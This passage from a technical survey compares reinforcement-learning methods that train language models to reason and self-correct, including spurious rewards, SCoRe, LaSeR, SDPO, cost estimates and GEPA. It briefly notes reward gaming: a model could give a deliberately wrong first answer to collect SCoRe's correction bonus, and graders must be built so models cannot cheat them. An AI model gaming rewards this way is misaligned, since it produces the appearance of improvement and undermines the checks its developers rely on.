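One reply is that the training in these comparisons was too short. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, additional training steps could expand the range of problems a model can solve with the company's earlier method, ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning). One of the programming models in the pass@k study had trained for 832 steps, whereas ProRL ran for thousands. However, NVIDIA reports that the gains shrank after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes got worse.

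Training length can't be the whole explanation, because nobody knows which problems were in a large model's original training text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. They defined a problem's difficulty by its number of arithmetic operations. They first trained the models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO using problems from one of four difficulty ranges. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

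On problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The model failed most of these training problems but could solve some in 128 attempts. Training on much harder or much easier problems was less effective.

This result is consistent with both sides of the dispute. Standard mathematics tests resemble text that large models have already seen, so on these tests reinforcement learning mostly makes known solutions more frequent. When problems go slightly beyond familiar material, it can teach a model to combine known steps into longer solutions than any in its earlier training.

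The model still has to know the basic steps before reinforcement learning begins. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of the initial training data made up of simple problems set in a second context, with different objects and wording. At 0% or 0.1%, GRPO did not carry the model's skills over to that context. At 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations. Mid-training, a bridging stage of ordinary training on harder material, also helped. With the same computing budget, mid-training followed by GRPO did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than GRPO alone.

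These models have 100 million weights and were trained on only one kind of problem, so the thresholds won't transfer directly to large models. The result still shows that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, which the pass@k comparisons had left in doubt.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to reproduce such gains in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Ordinary training lowered average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 0.5 points. In their alternative, they first used 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of the model's ability. A teacher model then supplied worked reasoning for 20 problems near that edge, and the model learned to imitate it before training with GRPO. After three such rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models' score.

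The teacher's reasoning is an outside source besides the verifier, so this gain doesn't show what a verifier can do alone. The gain fits the Countdown result, where a small set of examples gave reinforcement learning something to strengthen. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so one extra solved problem raises the score on either test by 3.3 points.

### Gains from random rewards

All these experiments rely on the assumption that feedback is partly responsible when a model improves. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can be badly wrong. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Rewards based on the true answers raised it by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more.

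The result is surprising because random rewards should have no systematic effect. A rollout's advantage $A_i$ is then unrelated to what the rollout contains, so before clipping the average update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = 0$$

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which can favour whatever the model already does often. If the clipping limits for each token are 0.8 and 1.2, a token with a probability of 85% can rise to 100% without reaching the upper limit, but the lower limit blocks further downward pushes once the probability drops below 68%. Random upward and downward pushes therefore no longer cancel out. In Qwen's case, the favoured habit was working through a problem by writing program code without running it. This habit rose from 65% of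 answers to over 90%, and happened to suit the test.

Other researchers dispute that explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes two alternatives. The first is that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards push the model towards recalling stored answers. The second alternative is that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and that stronger models suffer less from random rewards because fewer of their rewarded answers are wrong.

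A simpler possibility is that the starting score was too low. Liu and colleagues found that the same model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its usual prompt template and 69.0% with no template. That 18.4-point difference is almost as large as the gain from random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the original team, reports a 19.4% improvement from changing only the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also question the starting scores in several papers on reinforcement learning, including the one on random rewards.

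The most recent experiments suggest that neither memorised tests nor clipping is a complete explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and two released copies of the open model OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general training and one from just after mid-training began. They had each copy write a set of answers, gave the answers random rewards, and trained both copies on both sets.

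| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy trained on them | Accuracy before | Average after 16 runs | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General training | General training | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| General training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | General training | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more with identical answers and rewards, so the starting model made a difference. The prompt mattered too. When the team replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, a slightly later copy of the model rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. It never scored above 23% without the instruction.

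The average across runs is a better guide to what random rewards do than the best runs are, because random updates push different runs in different directions and a few happen to strengthen something useful. Picking out the run that reached 80% requires testing all 16 against the right answers, so the selection itself uses outside feedback.

To credit a gain to a particular reward, researchers therefore need to compare it with random rewards, choose the starting prompt well, and test more than one family of models. Much of the evidence on intrinsic rewards lacks these checks. The largest MATH-500 gain from majority-vote training came from the same Qwen model that improved so much with random rewards. The smaller gain by Llama 3.1 8B is more convincing because random rewards often failed to help Llama models.

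R1-Zero started from a different base model and improved far more on AIME than random rewards have been shown to achieve on a recent test. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen's gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whereas the finished R1 solved 75% of it. That accuracy probably came mostly from DeepSeek's accurate answer key, but the same may not be true of the growth in reflective words. Qwen's habit of reasoning in code became much more common when the rewards contained no information, so a habit can spread during training even if the feedback never favoured it. Repeating R1-Zero's training with random rewards would show how much of its use of "wait" and "let me check" came from the verifier.

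## Using a verifier to train self-checking

R1-Zero's training did not reward re-checking directly. Other methods use a verifier to reward the second attempt, the written reflection or the model's verdict on its own work. These methods need outside feedback during training, but most aim to produce a model that can review an answer without it. The extra training also takes computing time, so the fair baseline is ordinary RLVR with the same training budget, which few studies include.

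### Why imitating good corrections failed

By 2024, prompting alone had done little to improve self-correction. An obvious remedy was to fine-tune a model on successful corrections, and Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model solved MATH problems and then revised its solutions without being told whether they were right. One method, STaR, kept revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another, Pair-SFT, matched a wrong answer with a separately sampled right one, as if the second corrected the first. The team also tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right.

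| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

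The last two columns give shares of all problems. Fine-tuning mostly taught the models to leave their answers alone, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. The mistakes in the training examples also differed from the ones the model later made. As Pair-SFT training continued, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own new ones.

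Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch, because the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes, but it does not prevent the collapse. When the team rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow. A model can earn full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and on the training problems this works as well as learning to correct mistakes.

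### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe, the method Kumar and colleagues developed, makes that shortcut less rewarding:

1. **Separate the attempts.** Training rewards the second answer, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first answer close to what the base model would write. The model can then earn more reward only by revising better.
2. **Reward progress.** Training rewards both answers and adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$ to the second, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

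The constant $\alpha$ is ideally above 1. If $\alpha$ is 2, the reward for the second answer is 3 if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if both answers are right, 0 if both are wrong, and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

This bonus could encourage a model to give a wrong answer first and then correct it, because that earns a total reward of 3 across both answers, while two right answers earn only 2. This doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus.

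Before SCoRe training, the model corrected 9.7% of its wrong first answers and changed 30% of its right ones to wrong ones. After training, it corrected 14.5% of the wrong answers and spoiled 2.3% of the right ones, so most of the improvement in revision came from keeping right answers. A different Gemini model trained with SCoRe solved 52.4% of the HumanEval programming problems on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second, fixing far more programs than it broke.

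Kumar and colleagues tried to give every method the same number of samples and weight updates, which makes theirs one of the better comparisons with ordinary RLVR. On MATH, the model trained on single answers scored 61.8%. SCoRe's final answers scored 2.6 points higher, a difference of 13 problems out of 500, but SCoRe writes two solutions per problem. With a budget of 32 solutions, voting over 16 first answers and their corrections gained 10.5 points, while voting over 32 independent answers gained 7.4. Both votes used the SCoRe model, so a vote among answers from the model trained on single answers would be a fairer test. They report no ordinary RLVR run on HumanEval.

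### Imitation as a starting point

Later work found better uses for worked examples of correction. *S2r* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used them only to get the model into the habit of checking its answers before reinforcement learning. The examples alternate between solving and verifying, with up to four attempts and more attempts for harder problems. The failed attempts come from the model being trained, and the program skips them when it updates the weights so that the model doesn't learn to reproduce the mistakes.

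Models tend to check an answer by solving the problem again. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this, it recognised 91.2% of right answers but only 56.7% of wrong ones. When it checked answers without re-solving the problem, it recognised 82.8% of right answers and 68.0% of wrong ones. The team chose this more balanced style for the examples.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded either the final answer alone or every attempt and every verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 35.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks at the start, 59.3% after imitation and 62.4% after reinforcement learning with the final-answer reward. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 36.6%, 36.7% and 40.3% at the same stages, so almost all of its gain came from reinforcement learning. Neither result shows how much self-checking itself helped, because Ma and colleagues did not run ordinary RLVR from the same starting models. Qwen's gain from imitation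 is probably inflated too, because its low starting score on MATH-500 depends heavily on the prompt template.

In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models to correct a solution partway through instead of after a finished answer. They cut failed solutions in half, had the model continue each first half five times, and fine-tuned it on the continuations that reached the right answer. An R1-trained 7B model scored 37.5% on AIME 2025 after fine-tuning on 6,000 of these examples, compared with 34.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary correct solutions. The difference is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam, but the method also scored higher on the other six benchmarks. The first half of a failed solution may not contain the mistake, so some of the examples may teach ordinary solving instead of correction. The main comparison does not include RLVR.

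### Rewarding only the written reflection

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, take a different approach and give no direct reward for answers:

1. The model attempts a task, and a verifier checks the result. If it is right, nothing further happens.
2. If it is wrong, a prompt informs the model of the failure and asks for a short explanation that will help next time.
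3. The model tries again with its explanation in the context.
4. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO rewards the tokens of the explanation. The program sets the advantage of all other tokens to zero, including those of the correct answer.

The team tested this on function calling, where a model must choose a software tool and fill in its parameters, and on Countdown. In one Countdown puzzle, the model must make 76 from the numbers 4, 73, 4 and 23, and a solution is $(4 \times 23 - 73) \times 4$. To save time, the team trained each model only on tasks it had failed at least once.

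| Task and model | First try, before | Second try, before | First try, after | Second try, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6% | 34.8% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Function calling, Qwen2-7B | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Function calling, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9% | 70.9% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |
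| Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 17.8% |

The second-try scores depend on outside feedback during use, because the model retries only when the verifier reports a failure, as in the experiments with oracle labels. The first-try scores don't depend on such feedback, and they rose by an average of 7.8 points on function calling and 12.3 on Countdown.

Much of the benefit therefore appeared in answers written without any reflection. Bensal and colleagues suggest that training on reflections improved the models' reasoning in general. Alternatively, some reflections may have contained part of a solution, so rewarding them also rewarded solving the task. The reflections probably improved too. Qwen2-7B repaired about 9% of its failed function calls before training and 18% after, though some of those repairs may be luck, and the experiment did not test retries without a reflection.

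The study doesn't compare the method with ordinary GRPO on the same tasks, but another result suggests that ordinary training might do well. In this study, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-3B reached 33.9% on first tries and 47.3% with a retry. In Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiment, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% when trained with rewards for its answers, although the puzzles and settings may have differed.

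Similar methods now train agents. In *R³L* (2026), a 7B model's retries earned more reward than its first attempts 73.9% of the time in ALFWorld but only 36.5% in WebShop, where Reflexion had also struggled. *R³L* adds fine-tuning on verified corrections because models trained with related methods that lacked it had become worse at reflecting. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), the reflection is a new set of standing instructions for an agent. The reward for writing them is the agent's average score when it repeats the previous batch of tasks under those instructions. The instructions are meant for future tasks, but this reward can also favour advice that works only on the old ones.

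### Rewarding a model for judging its own answers

A verifier's result can also serve as the correct answer when a model is trained to judge its own solutions. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RISE. The model solves a batch of problems, then receives some of its solutions back with the scoring rules and predicts their scores. A single training update rewards both correct solutions and correct predictions.

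LaSeR, from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, avoids writing a separate check. When a solution ends, the program reads the probability that the model gives to one otherwise unused token $z$. Training adds a penalty for the difference between a score based on that probability and the verifier's reward $r$:

$$\Big(\beta_v\big[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y) - c\big] - r\Big)^2$$

For the Qwen models, $\beta_v$ is 0.1 and $c$, the typical log-probability of $z$ before training, is −23. The target is therefore −13 after a right solution and −23 after a wrong one, and a log-probability above −18 counts as approval. Even at −13, the probability is only about two in a million, so the signal hardly affects what the model writes. LaSeR also uses the score during training, as 10% of the advantage.

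Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, removed the reward for solving and trained a model only to judge its own solutions, half of them right and half wrong. In another version, they alternated between training it to solve and training it to judge.

These three methods take their rewards from an answer key. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) also rewards the quality of the reflection. In the first stage, SCFT, a model critiques its own solutions and is fine-tuned on the critiques that the answer key confirms. In the second stage, RLERR, a strong outside model such as GPT-4o reads the whole chain of thought and scores its reflections from 0 to 10. A reflection that approves a wrong step or rejects a right one can score at most 2.

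| Method | What the added reward favours | Judge | Effect on checking | Solving, compared with ordinary RL | Extra training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Predicting a solution's score | Answer key | Accuracy up 23 to 48 points | 0.4 to 1.2 points higher | One-eighth more rollouts |
| LaSeR | A hidden score that matches correctness | Answer key | F1 up 22 to 39 points | 0.5 to 2.0 points higher | Almost none |
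| Self-verification only | Right verdicts, with no reward for solving | Answer key | Accuracy up 1 to 16 points | 0.5 lower to 1.5 higher | About twice the rollouts |
| Alternating self-verification | Right verdicts, between periods of solving | Answer key | Not reported separately | 0.9 to 2.5 points higher | Some, at equal steps |
| RLERR | Accurate, specific and useful reflections | Outside model | No direct comparison | About 5 points higher at its peak on one exam | The outside model's calls |

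Solving improved much less than checking. LaSeR gives the best evidence on whether one causes the other, because it uses nearly the same amount of compute as ordinary GRPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, its F1 score for checking rose from 49.2% to 79.6%, while average accuracy at solving problems rose from 41.8% to 42.7%. (F1 here combines accuracy on right solutions with accuracy on wrong ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero.) When Yang and colleagues left the self-score out of the advantage, checking stayed just as good but solving fell to 41.1%, so a model can evidently become much better at judging its answers without producing better ones.

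RISE measures checking by plain accuracy, which is easier to score well on. Its 1.5B model solved an average of 24.4% of the problems, so it could have reached about three-quarters checking accuracy by rejecting every solution. Its actual checking accuracy was 74.5%. The evidence is stronger on MATH, where the model solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 75.9% of its solutions correctly.

Chen and colleagues' result looks stronger, since training only on verdicts roughly matched training on solutions. It also shortened the 7B model's outputs from an average of 4,458 tokens to 1,152. But the baseline trained on solutions may be weak. The 7B model scored 70.9% on MATH-500 after 1,000 steps of training on solutions, but 73.8% with no such training in the RISE team's tests, which used different sampling settings. Training on solutions apparently did help on the AMC problems, where it also beat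 training on verdicts by 65.3% to 59.7%.

The comparison matched the number of training steps but not the compute. At each step, the self-verification program sampled 1,024 solutions to judge and then 1,024 verdicts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding self-verification to ordinary training increases the compute required. Whether either version would beat ordinary RLVR with the same total compute is untested.

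Trained checking is more clearly useful for choosing among several answers. RISE's 7B model averaged 49.8% when it sampled eight answers per question and weighted the votes by its own verdicts, compared with 48.3% for an ordinarily trained model with the same voting procedure. LaSeR's self-scores also improved voting in mathematics. They were less reliable on general questions, where their F1 score stayed between 65% and 70% during training and adding them to the advantage made performance worse.

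### An outside judge for reflections

SCFT raised the average accuracy of an R1-trained 7B model on four benchmarks from 58.5% to 61.7%, and RLERR then raised it to 65.1%. Fine-tuning on an equal number of the model's own correct solutions reached only 59.1%, so the model seems to have learned something more from the critiques. Wang and colleagues did not train this model with ordinary RLVR for comparison.

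For a 1.5B model tested on AIME 2024, rewarding only outcomes or only reflections left accuracy at around 42% to 44%, while combining the two rewards produced a peak near 49%. However, the reported accuracy of the finished combined model is 44.2%, close to the single-reward results. The comparison also leaves out the resources used by the outside judge.

The study's measure of effective reflection, the share of reflective phrases that appear in correct responses, is also weak. If every response contained the same number of such phrases, this share would equal the model's accuracy, so it can rise without any improvement in reflection. In a separate test, the trained 7B model revised another model's answers to AIME 2024, which raised accuracy from 23.3% to 50.0%. But it scored 63.1% when it solved the exam itself, so it could have achieved the gain by ignoring the other model's work.

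### Proofs that no answer key can grade

R1's training left out mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek later trained a language model, the verifier, to grade them. Experts graded proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier learned to list each proof's faults and match the experts' grades. The verifier could give the right grade while inventing faults, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real.

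The prover then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it in the verifier's format. Its reward depended on the proof's grade and on the accuracy of the assessment, so it got a higher reward for identifying a fault than for calling a faulty proof complete. The prover can keep revising a proof until it finds nothing more to fix in its own assessment. As the prover improved, the team used more computing time to label difficult new proofs through repeated verification, which reduced the need for human grading.

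The model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and, using a lot of computing time per problem, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Ordinary RLVR with an answer key can't serve as a baseline for such proofs. The closest equivalent would be a prover rewarded only for the verifier's grade. The competition results don't include one, so they don't show how much the self-assessment contributed.

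### Distilling feedback into the weights

A failed program often produces an error message that identifies the line and the input, but GRPO uses only the fact that it failed. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, trains on the message as well. The model first answers normally. The program then puts the feedback $f$ in the context and recomputes the probability of every token in the original answer, without generating a new one. The advantage of a possible token $v$ at position $t$ is

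$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the error message lowers a token's probability from 60% to 10%, the token's advantage is −1.79. If it raises a token's probability from 5% to 50%, the advantage is +2.30. Training moves the probabilities the model gives without feedback towards those it gives with feedback. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, while SDPO can single out the tokens that caused the failure.

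In one example, Qwen3-8B writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." A copy of the model that sees this feedback assigns lower probabilities mainly at the point where the code sets the upper limit. So the model largely finds the mistake itself, and this worked better with larger models. To keep training stable, the copy changes more slowly than the model being trained.

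Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with a tuned, improved version of GRPO for five hours on the same hardware. The only outside feedback was whether an answer was right, so SDPO used a correct answer to the same question as feedback for wrong ones.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
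| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

Given equal time on equal hardware, SDPO did better than GRPO in seven of the ten cases. This is close to the comparison that most other studies lack. SDPO's average lead was 3.3 points, but only 1.0 point without Olmo3's chemistry result. Its answers were also up to 11 times shorter than GRPO's, so a model can learn from its mistakes during training without writing more reflection afterwards.

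The advantage was larger when real error messages were available. On LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. In this comparison, SDPO received more outside information than GRPO and also used it differently. Feedback can also come from another model. *MulFeRL* (2026) runs SDPO with written comments from GPT-4o, which take extra compute that a count of generated answers doesn't include.

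Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO on single programming problems that the base model solved less than 3% of the time even with 64 attempts. GRPO learns nothing from such a problem until one attempt succeeds, whereas SDPO can update the weights after every failure. Repeated sampling needed about three times as many attempts as SDPO to be equally likely to find a solution. This still requires a verifier, because each attempt has to be run before the model can learn from it.

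## What each approach costs

Training against a verifier has high initial costs, including computing time, questions, verifiers and engineers' work. It can also make each answer more expensive, because many trained models reason at length. Extra model calls, longer reasoning and tool use add to the expense of every question and to the time a user waits.

| Approach | Paid once | Paid on every question |
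|---|---|---|
| Training against a verifier | Compute, questions, verifiers, practice environments | Often longer reasoning |
| Training on confidence or votes | Compute, questions | Depends on the length the model learns |
| Reflexion, CRITIC | A working tool or evaluator | Extra calls, tool use, longer context |
| Prompted self-correction | Almost nothing | Extra calls, longer context |

### DeepSeek's training bill

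The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* gives these costs, assuming that renting a GPU costs $2 an hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. The program graded 512 outputs for each of 10,400 updates, or 5,324,800 in total. Each output cost about 3.8 cents, including its share of the weight updates, so a group of 16 cost about 61 cents. DeepSeek paid about the same for groups whose rewards were all equal, even though the model learned nothing about the task from them.

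The largest cost missing from the $294,000 is that of training the base model, V3. DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on V3 gives a total of about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at the same rental price. That is 19 times the cost of turning V3 into R1. The table also leaves out failed runs, staff, questions and reward models. The team first tested its approach on a model with about 30 billion weights, using different GPUs, and doesn't report what that cost.

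### Compute and environments at larger companies

In 2025, around the time of OpenAI's o3 model, the research firm SemiAnalysis said AI companies generally spent little on reinforcement learning. That has changed for at least some models. Digital Applied's marketing blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than pretraining the base model took. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, though that total covers all research, not just reinforcement learning.

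Estimates for a single training task are easier to check. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* uses xAI's Grok 4 price of $15 per million output tokens and a typical length of 100,000 tokens per attempt at a difficult task, so one attempt costs $1.50. If the model makes 64 attempts on each of five passes through the data, the task uses $480 of compute, close to Mechanize's figure of about $500. Mechanize expected this cost to rise about fivefold within a year. It sells training environments, so it has an interest in persuading customers that cheap tasks are a false economy. A discussion on Redwood Research's blog includes another estimate, $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, which one commenter considered 10 to 100 times too low.

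The tasks also cost money. An environment is the setting where a model practises, such as a code repository or a copy of a website, together with the actions it can take there. Barber and Denain consulted 18 people at AI companies and environment suppliers, who mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, and exclusive rights multiply a price by four or five. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year.

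The roughly 80,000 reasoning questions DeepSeek lists for R1 would have cost $16 million at $200 each, more than 50 times R1's reported training cost. DeepSeek avoided much of that expense by using exam and competition problems that already had answers. Companies training agents to do office work have fewer ready-made tasks.

Much of the price of a task goes toward building a grader that a model can't cheat. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that this takes many rounds of testing. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves, so a company that keeps training has to keep buying or building harder ones. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

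### Extra calls and longer reasoning

One round of prompted self-correction takes three calls: answer, review and revise. Each further round adds two, so two rounds take five. The context grows each time because the model rereads the question and all its earlier answers and reviews. If these have lengths $L_q$, $L_a$ and $L_r$ in tokens, then $n$ rounds require

$$\text{tokens read} = (2n+1)L_q + n(n+1)L_a + n^2L_r, \qquad \text{tokens written} = (n+1)L_a + nL_r$$

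For a 200-token question, 1,000-token answers and 500-token reviews, the totals are:

| Rounds of review | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 3,100 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 5 | 9,000 | 4,000 |

Each round of reflection processes the text of earlier rounds again, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Providers usually charge less for input than for output, and they can cache some of the computation for repeated text. The delay is harder to reduce because each call can start only after the previous one finishes, whereas independent answers for a majority vote can run at the same time.

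A reasoning model needs only one call but may write many more tokens. The small R1-trained model in Jin and colleagues' programming experiments initially wrote about 7,300 tokens per problem, nearly three times as many as one round of review in the example above. Some of this length is overthinking, meaning reasoning that continues after it helps too little to justify the extra tokens.

When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning early, its outputs became 29.9% shorter and its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. If $L$ is the average full length in tokens, the shortened outputs used $0.701L/0.809 \approx 0.87L$ tokens per right answer. The remaining reasoning used $0.299L/0.038 \approx 7.9L$ tokens for each additional right answer, about nine times as many. Those extra tokens may be worth using for a bug fix in important software, but probably not for a practice quiz.

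Much of the length of reasoning models' outputs may be avoidable. Two methods from 2026, SDPO and training on self-verification alone, made outputs far shorter with little or no loss of average accuracy. Both results come from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so they don't show that every long chain of thought can be shortened safely.

### When training pays for itself

Let $F$ be the one-time cost of training, $c_R$ the cost of answering a question with reflection and $c_T$ the cost with the trained model. After $N$ questions, reflection has cost $Nc_R$ and training has cost $F + Nc_T$. The totals are equal when

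$$N^* = \frac{F}{c_R - c_T}$$

This assumes that both methods are equally accurate. Here $F$ is DeepSeek's $294,000, and both methods use Grok 4's price of $15 per million output tokens, since reinforcement learning doesn't change a model's size. One round of review in the example costs 3.75 cents, not counting input tokens, which are cheaper.

| Tokens the trained model writes | Cost per question | Questions needed to break even |
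|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 cents | 13.1 million |
| 2,000 | 3.0 cents | 39.2 million |
| 2,500 | 3.75 cents | Never |
| 7,300 | 10.95 cents | Never |

If the trained model's reasoning costs more than the reviews it replaces, every question adds to the loss. Training can then pay only through better answers. Suppose a right answer is worth $v$ dollars and the trained model's accuracy is higher by $\Delta$. The break-even point becomes

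$$N^* = \frac{F}{v\Delta - (c_T - c_R)}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. At 7,300 tokens, the trained model costs 7.2 cents more per question. With a 10-point lead in accuracy, it can pay for itself only if a right answer is worth more than 72 cents. At $2 per right answer, it breaks even after about 2.3 million questions, and with a 50-point lead after about 317,000. The lead has to be measured against the best use of the same money, and 7,300 tokens would also pay for a majority vote among seven 1,000-token answers.

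The right value of $F$ depends on who is paying. DeepSeek released R1's weights publicly, so someone who downloads the model pays nothing for its training and only has to decide whether the better answers justify the longer reasoning. A company training a model for its own tasks has to include the cost of environments, staff and failed runs in $F$.

Epoch AI argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, partly because smaller models learn from the outputs of larger ones. If token prices halve while $F$ stays the same, a trained model whose only advantage is a lower running cost must answer twice as many questions to break even. A trained model that costs more to run but gives better answers breaks even sooner.

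### GEPA: a better prompt instead of new weights

A developer can also use outside feedback to improve a prompt once and then keep it for all later questions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, presented a method for this and compared it with GRPO. GEPA repeats four steps:

1. **Select.** The program picks a prompt from a pool, favouring prompts that score best on many individual validation questions. A prompt that is mediocre on average can survive if it does best on a few.
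2. **Run.** The model attempts three training tasks with that prompt. An evaluator returns scores and written feedback, such as which documents a search failed to find.
3. **Reflect.** A language model reads the attempts and the feedback and rewrites the prompt.
4. **Test.** If the new prompt does better on the same three tasks, the program scores it on the validation questions and adds it to the pool.

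The program returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. The table shows test scores for Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
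| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks, and GRPO did better on AIME. Averaged over all six, GEPA scored about six points higher. Its complete runs used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO's. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts.

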